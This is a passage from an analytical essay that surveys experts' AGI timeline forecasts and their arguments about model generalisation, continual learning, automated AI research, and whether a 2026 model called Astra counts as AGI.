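The experts' dates are harder to assess than their reasons, which can be compared with the experimental evidence. In October 2025, Karpathy said that AI agents were about a decade from working properly. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, Karpathy based this on intuition from 15 years of experience with predictions. It isn't clear whether he meant useful agents or full AGI.

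Experts also revise their AGI forecasts quickly. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize who now works at Google DeepMind, expected AGI in 2045 or later, according to Metacast's *AGI is Still 30 Years Away* (2025). By November 2026, his median date for full automation was 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo leads the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*. tportal's *AI apokalipsa se odgađa?* reports that in January 2026 he and his co-authors expected fully autonomous programming in the early 2030s and superintelligence around 2034. Ten months later, Kokotajlo thought it slightly more likely than not that AI companies would fully automate their research in 2027, according to Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026).

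Many of these experts also have money at stake, so their arguments deserve more weight than the dates they predict. Some run companies founded on the idea that current models lack something essential, while others sell the models or the chips that run them.

### Do models generalise far worse than people?

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the start-up Safe Superintelligence, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026) summarises his view that AI had an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025 and is now returning to an age of research. He argues that people learn far more than models from the same amount of experience, and that larger models with more data won't close the gap. If AGI requires learning as people do, it will need a new method, and nobody knows when someone will find one.

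*The data black hole at the center of AI*, an essay by podcast host Dwarkesh Patel, estimates that leading AI models train on roughly 100,000 to a million times as much language as a person encounters by adulthood. A person who takes in 2,000 words an hour will have encountered about 200 million by then, while the models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens.

For the second premise, Patel uses the Chinchilla scaling law, a formula for a language model's prediction error:

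L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the error that no amount of training can remove. The other letters are fitted constants, with α about 0.34 and β about 0.28. When a developer splits a computing budget optimally between model size and data, the size term is β/α, or 0.82, times the data term. An infinitely large model would have no size term, so its data term could be 1.82 times as large for the same total error. It would therefore need about 8.5 times less data (1.82^(1/0.28)). Patel puts the figure at roughly 10. On this formula, size alone can't make up a 100,000-fold difference.

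Comparing the total data that models and people learn from overstates the gap for any one subject, because one model learns dozens of languages and thousands of subjects while a person learns only a few. Patel replies that models still need enormous amounts of material after pretraining. Companies hire hundreds of experts to teach a model one skill, whereas an educated person can learn another programming language with far less help. He also rejects the idea that evolution gave people the equivalent of pretraining, because the human genome is about 3 gigabytes and the largest models take up terabytes.

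The formula describes only learning that changes a model's weights. Within a single session, Astra learned most levels of the ARC-AGI-3 games more efficiently than the median human tester. The evidence therefore supports Sutskever's claim much better for training than for learning in context, at least when the new task is a short game with fixed rules. This is consistent with the controlled experiments, in which models could reverse a fact in the prompt but not one learned through fine-tuning. However, none of those experiments gave people the same lessons, and the students who read about the general also failed to use what they knew.

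Sutskever has not publicly revised his view. In August 2026, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* reported unconfirmed claims that SSI had built a model whose weights change as it reads a document. Some of the speculation came from an SSI investor. If the claims are true, they would support Sutskever's view that AI needed a new method, but would also mean that one was found quickly.

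### What do companies' training methods reveal?

AI companies pay for training environments that teach particular skills, such as using a web browser or building a financial model in Excel. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, argues that this spending makes sense only if AGI is not close:

1. A system that learned as people do would pick up such skills at work.
2. Teaching them in advance would then be a waste of money.
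3. The companies are spending heavily on teaching them in advance.
4. The companies therefore expect their models to go on learning poorly at work.

Patel illustrates the problem with a biologist whose job includes deciding whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage (a type of immune cell) or only looks like one. An AI researcher told her that a model could easily be trained to do this. Patel argues that because her laboratory prepares slides in its own way and will have another small task next week, building a new training process for each task would cost more than it saved, whereas a human assistant would learn from a few corrections.

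The fourth step doesn't follow from the others. A company might teach Excel because customers will pay for that skill this year, even if it expects better learners in three years. It might also hope, as Barnett and colleagues do, that enough varied training will produce general ability. Patel accepts that teaching a common tool once is cheaper than having every copy of a model learn it separately. His argument is stronger for skills specific to one employer, where small costs at each workplace add up to a very large total across the economy.

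Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the open-model developer Zyphra, once thought that models' need for so much expert-written training material showed they lacked the core of learning that AGI must have. This moved him slightly towards longer timelines. By September 2026, he was more optimistic. In a discussion published as *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he said that reinforcement learning already generalises in practice. He could imagine models that excel at every benchmark and still fall short in real settings, but he considered a lasting failure of that kind unlikely.

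Others who expect AGI soon also argue that transfer will improve with scale, because training in more environments teaches general skills such as recovering from mistakes. Hernandez and colleagues' results support this for pretraining, but the evidence for RL is weaker. In Hu and colleagues' comparison, larger models did not clearly transfer better, though all were far smaller than today's leading models.

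In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin describes a change that both sides have to explain. In late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 made it practical to leave substantial programming projects to an agent. Karpathy had called agents "slop" in October, but two months later he wrote that a "powerful alien tool" was transforming his profession. Wiblin knew of no progress on continual learning that could explain the change, and he attributed it to scaling and RL, which made models less likely to fail at any one step of a long task.

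Greater reliability can have this effect without any transfer. An agent that makes a fatal mistake on 1% of steps has an even chance of completing about 69 steps. If the rate falls to 0.5%, that number doubles to about 138. Karpathy's reversal is therefore good evidence that agents became useful for programming sooner than he had expected, but weak evidence about how well they handle unfamiliar work. He did not give a new date to replace his ten-year forecast.

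Wiblin cites METR's rule of thumb that a model always succeeds on about a third of tasks at its 50% time horizon, sometimes succeeds on another third, and never succeeds on the rest. By this rule, repeated attempts can help only with the tasks it sometimes completes.

Patel underestimated the economic value of AI models without human-like learning. In December 2025, he expected models to earn hundreds of billions of dollars a year by 2030, after significant progress on continual learning. By July 2026, according to Wiblin, OpenAI and Anthropic were on course for a combined annual revenue rate of over $200 billion by the end of the year.

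Patel has since put the question more cautiously. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, he calls it an open empirical question whether RL would generalise to all kinds of work if companies spent a trillion dollars on environments. He doubts it because models have improved slowly at operating a computer through its screen, even though a program can often check the result. He thinks progress has been slow because developers can't have a thousand agents repeat the same purchase on a real shopping site, whereas they can give each agent a copy of the same code repository. Many valuable skills are even harder to practise this way, since nobody can rerun an election or a court case a thousand times to see which argument worked.

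The Limitless Podcast reported in 2025 that Patel put the chance of AGI by 2040 at 60%. In November 2026, he told Erdil that he had given reasons why superintelligence could come soon. He now appears to take short timelines more seriously, although he still considers learning on the job a major gap.

### Is learning after deployment necessary?

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed think that learning after deployment is essential to intelligence. Their "big world hypothesis" is that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator. If so, an agent's knowledge is always an approximation that the agent has to keep correcting, and no amount of training in advance can be enough for a model whose weights then stay fixed. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton estimates that language models represent about a quarter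 of intelligence.

The large number of skills specific to one employer supports their premise. But the argument is about what current models lack and doesn't imply that AGI is far away. One obstacle to continual learning is catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses old skills as it learns new ones. Sutton says this is "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backprop, an algorithm that regularly resets a few of a network's least useful units so that it can keep learning. If he is right, continual learning could arrive soon. He and Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build such agents, so they have a stake in the claims that current models lack continual learning and that the problem can be solved.

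Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" argued that methods which make the most of growing computing power eventually outperform others, and many readers took it as support for ever-larger language models. R&D World reports that Sutton has since praised Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of these models, for arguing that they are limited. Marcus presents this as a change of mind. Sutton says his view is the ordinary one, and that until recently nobody needed the word "continual" because all learning was continual.

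The opposing argument is that in-context learning and written notes can substitute for updating a model's weights. New employees often take six months to become fully productive. If a model could keep six months of work in its context and learn from it as well as a person does, it would not need to change its weights. Its inefficiency in training would hardly matter, because the developer pays for training once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions.

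Patel objects that a record of everything a model has seen can't grow forever, and that compressing experience into weights helps people generalise from it. A model that keeps its experience only in context also can't pass on what it learns. He estimates that 30% to 50% of an AI company's computing goes to running models for users, and almost none of that work improves the next model.

The experiments give each side some support. Lampinen and colleagues found that models used facts more flexibly from the prompt than from their weights. Treutlein and colleagues found the reverse for information that had to be inferred from thousands of examples, such as the location of a hidden city. A firm's written policies resemble facts that can be put in a prompt, but its customers' habits may resemble information that has to be inferred from many examples. Astra learned quickly within a session, but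 the ARC-AGI-3 games provide far less than six months of experience.

In early 2026, the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas predicted that someone would solve continual learning "in a satisfying way" that year, according to gu-log's *Anthropic Researcher's Bold 2026 Prediction* (2026). In September, Millidge still treated it as unsolved. Patel had expected companies to release something they called continual learning in 2026, but thought that reaching human level might take another five to ten years. He expects it to improve gradually, as in-context learning has since GPT-3.

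### Could automated research solve the problem?

People who expect AGI very soon often accept that current models learn inefficiently. Kokotajlo's argument is that AI companies need to automate only one occupation, their own:

1. AI systems will soon be able to do all the work of AI research.
2. Research will then speed up greatly.
3. Faster research will remove the remaining weaknesses, including the need for so much data.

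The result would be superintelligence, meaning AI more competent than any human expert. On this argument, broad transfer could come at the end of the process, and AI could reach the critical stage with skills mostly confined to programming and research.

Kokotajlo puts the chance of superintelligence before 2029 at over 50%, while Erdil puts it at 10% to 20% over the next three years. They disagree mainly about whether research would speed up enough to produce superintelligence that soon. AI systems would have to keep finding large improvements with a fixed supply of chips and little new real-world data, and each improvement would have to make the next one easier to find. Erdil thinks there is too little evidence to be confident that this would continue for long.

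Small differences at each step can produce most of this disagreement, even between people who see much the same evidence. If each of the three steps has an 80% chance of happening in time, given the ones before it, the chance of all three is 51%. At 60% each, it is 22%. These figures are illustrative, not the two men's own estimates. Both men agree that even the lower probability would justify serious planning.

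The first step looks more plausible than it did a year ago. According to Mowshowitz's *AI #193*, Anthropic told prospective investors in a stock-market filing that it might "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatic acceleration due to AI. But in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) answers no, based on early results from InnovationEval, an Epoch AI test. Programming is also only part of AI research, and as models take over more of it, researchers are increasingly left with the work that models do less well.

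In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (October 2026), Lambert accepts much of the first step and rejects the third. He expects agents to become superhuman within a few years at the engineering that improves training speed and the cost of an answer, because both are easy to measure. He also thinks they could automate pretraining research in two to three years, at least for the choice of data and network design in today's class of models. But he expects the resulting models to be cheaper and better, not different in kind, and he doubts that they will have economically valuable superhuman abilities outside mathematics and programming.

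Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* also distinguishes possible faster progress within the present approach from a possible change in the nature of AI. Patel finds it implausible that current models would produce such a change. Researchers have worked on human-like learning for most of a century, and he doubts that a system without a child's ability to learn will solve it.

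A system can discover a method it doesn't use itself, which weakens that objection. OpenAI's models have produced new results in mathematics, including the disproof of a central conjecture in discrete geometry. But a proof can be checked step by step, while the value of a new learning method may become clear only after an expensive training run. The few direct tests so far are discouraging. Models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful, and in Sun and colleagues' experiments, RL almost never led a small model to a new method.

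In the September discussion, Patel asked for the most likely technical reason that superintelligence might not have transformed the world by 2036. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, pointed to bottlenecks. Each new model impresses people for about a month, and then its weaknesses limit the work. A model that writes far more code than a person doesn't make a researcher a hundred times more productive. This applies Jones and Tonetti's weak-links argument to a single laboratory. Charlie O'Neill, head of model training at Baseten, thought the answer depended on how far the present combination of transformers and RL is from the best possible learner. If the field stays with that combination, even millions of automated researchers might run into its limits.

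### How forecasts depend on transfer and definitions

For the AI Futures Project's reasoning to hold, skill at the programming tasks in METR's tests must transfer to real research, and success at AI research must lead to ability in everything else. Naam disputes the first condition, citing records from inside AI companies. He adds that the time horizon of OpenAI's models at 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the *AI 2027* scenario implied. If he is right, the forecast puts automated research too early, even if it is correct about what follows.

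A reader's comment on *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy* quotes Kokotajlo, of the AI Futures Project, as suggesting about an 8% chance per year of a breakthrough, such as continual learning, that would lead to superhuman programmers within a year or two. At a constant 8%, the chance of at least one such breakthrough in five years would be about 34%. Someone who thinks current methods can't reach AGI could therefore still see a substantial chance of it within a decade.

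Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, includes transfer in the criteria for resolving its questions about AI. Its question about "weakly general" AI requires one system to pass several tests, including a conversation test and the SAT mathematics exam. The system must also learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from less than 100 hours of play, and its training data must include fewer than ten SAT exams. Because these two conditions limit experience, the question is closer to Chollet's skill-acquisition efficiency than a test of skill alone would be. A more demanding question includes tasks such as directing a robot to assemble a model car, and forecasters expect a system to meet its criteria several years later. Both questions require a single unified system, which would rule out a collection of 5,000 separate models.

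The Forecasting Research Institute surveys AI experts and people with strong forecasting records. One of its questions describes slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030, and the rapid scenario includes superhuman achievements in several unrelated fields. Strong transfer would make that breadth more likely, but achievements that came from separate training in each field would also fit the scenario. The answers therefore depend on beliefs about transfer, spending and adoption, and a change in the answers could come from a change in any of these beliefs.

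The definition of the target can affect a forecast as much as the evidence does. Cotra (2026), in *Six milestones for AI automation*, warns that for people who expect powerful AI within a few years, a change of definition can easily double or triple the median forecast. She once defined full automation of AI research as the point at which the leading company could fire all its technical staff and its progress would slow by less than 25%. A much earlier milestone is the point at which AI could make any progress without them. AI might reach the second milestone years before the first, and journalists could describe either as the automation of AI research.

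### Did AGI arrive with Astra?

After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said that an "AGI era" had begun and that, in his personal view, "we're there". Jensen Huang, the head of chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither gave a definition or a test.

Both had used the term loosely before. According to R&D World, Huang had already said that AGI existed, but his example was an agent that creates a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. He put the chance of 100,000 such agents building a company like Nvidia at zero. Brockman had earlier said he was 70% to 80% of the way to believing AGI was here, and expected it to remain uneven and still have trouble with some simple tasks. Formosa Deportiva's *OpenAI hails new era of artificial general intelligence with Astra model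 release* reports that days before the release, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called AGI "a very poorly defined term" at best.

The AGI Society, a research association, compared Astra with tests that researchers have proposed over several decades and noted that no test of AGI is generally accepted. Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest FrontierMath problems, 72.6% on a test of computer use and 41.4% on AutomationBench. Nobody had tried it on some of the other proposed tests. The Society also distinguished Astra's achievements from those of a more capable internal OpenAI model, which had produced the company's proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. Astra helped to formalise and verify that solution.

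The best evidence for Brockman's claim is Astra's performance on ARC-AGI-3. But the ARC Prize Foundation itself cautioned that even a near-perfect score does not prove that a system is AGI.

In his reply to Huang, Marcus cited ten varied tasks that he and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had chosen earlier. They had agreed that success on at least eight would be strong evidence of generality. One task is to learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and others involve understanding films, writing books and making scientific discoveries. Astra might do well on the video game task, but it would still need to succeed on at least seven others to meet the threshold.

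Astra also falls short of the economic definition in OpenAI's charter, since its agents still fail at much of the work that OpenAI's researchers give them. It comes closest to AGI on definitions that emphasise breadth of knowledge or quick learning within a session. Henry Papadatos of the French nonprofit SaferAI told the Guardian, as tportal reports, that the term AGI made more sense when AI systems could only play chess or Go, because today's systems are already fairly general.

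### What would change each side's mind?

Few of these people have set a formal test for themselves, but several have made predictions or stated conditions that others can check.

| Observation | Whose view it would challenge |
|---|---|
| AI companies have not fully automated their research by the end of 2029 | Kokotajlo, who thinks 2027 slightly more likely than not but allows for 2028 or 2029 |
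| AI systems keep speeding up research by large amounts with a fixed supply of chips | Erdil, who considers the evidence for this too weak |
| Models learn a firm's own tasks from ordinary feedback, without special training | Patel, whose case for longer timelines rests on their inability to do so |
| One system completes eight of the ten tasks | Marcus, who agreed in advance that this would be strong evidence of generality |
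| Models gain superhuman abilities of economic value outside mathematics and programming | Lambert, who doubts that this will follow from faster engineering |

Erdil also expects that in 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game sold on Steam, a large online shop. He expects it to control robots that fold laundry at about human speed, too. Both predictions are directly relevant to transfer. If AI beats games its developers had not trained it to play, that would show that quick learning extends well beyond short puzzles. Failure would suggest that even his longer timeline is too optimistic.

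In the title of a post that Wiblin lists, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt says he would radically shorten his timelines if Claude Mythos had really made Anthropic's employees four times as productive. Arvind Narayanan says in AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) that his view of AI as a normal technology holds unless the trend breaks, for example because AI systems begin to improve themselves. But he doubts that any milestone inside a laboratory would suddenly put everyone out of work, so evidence from ordinary workplaces would matter more to him than another benchmark record.
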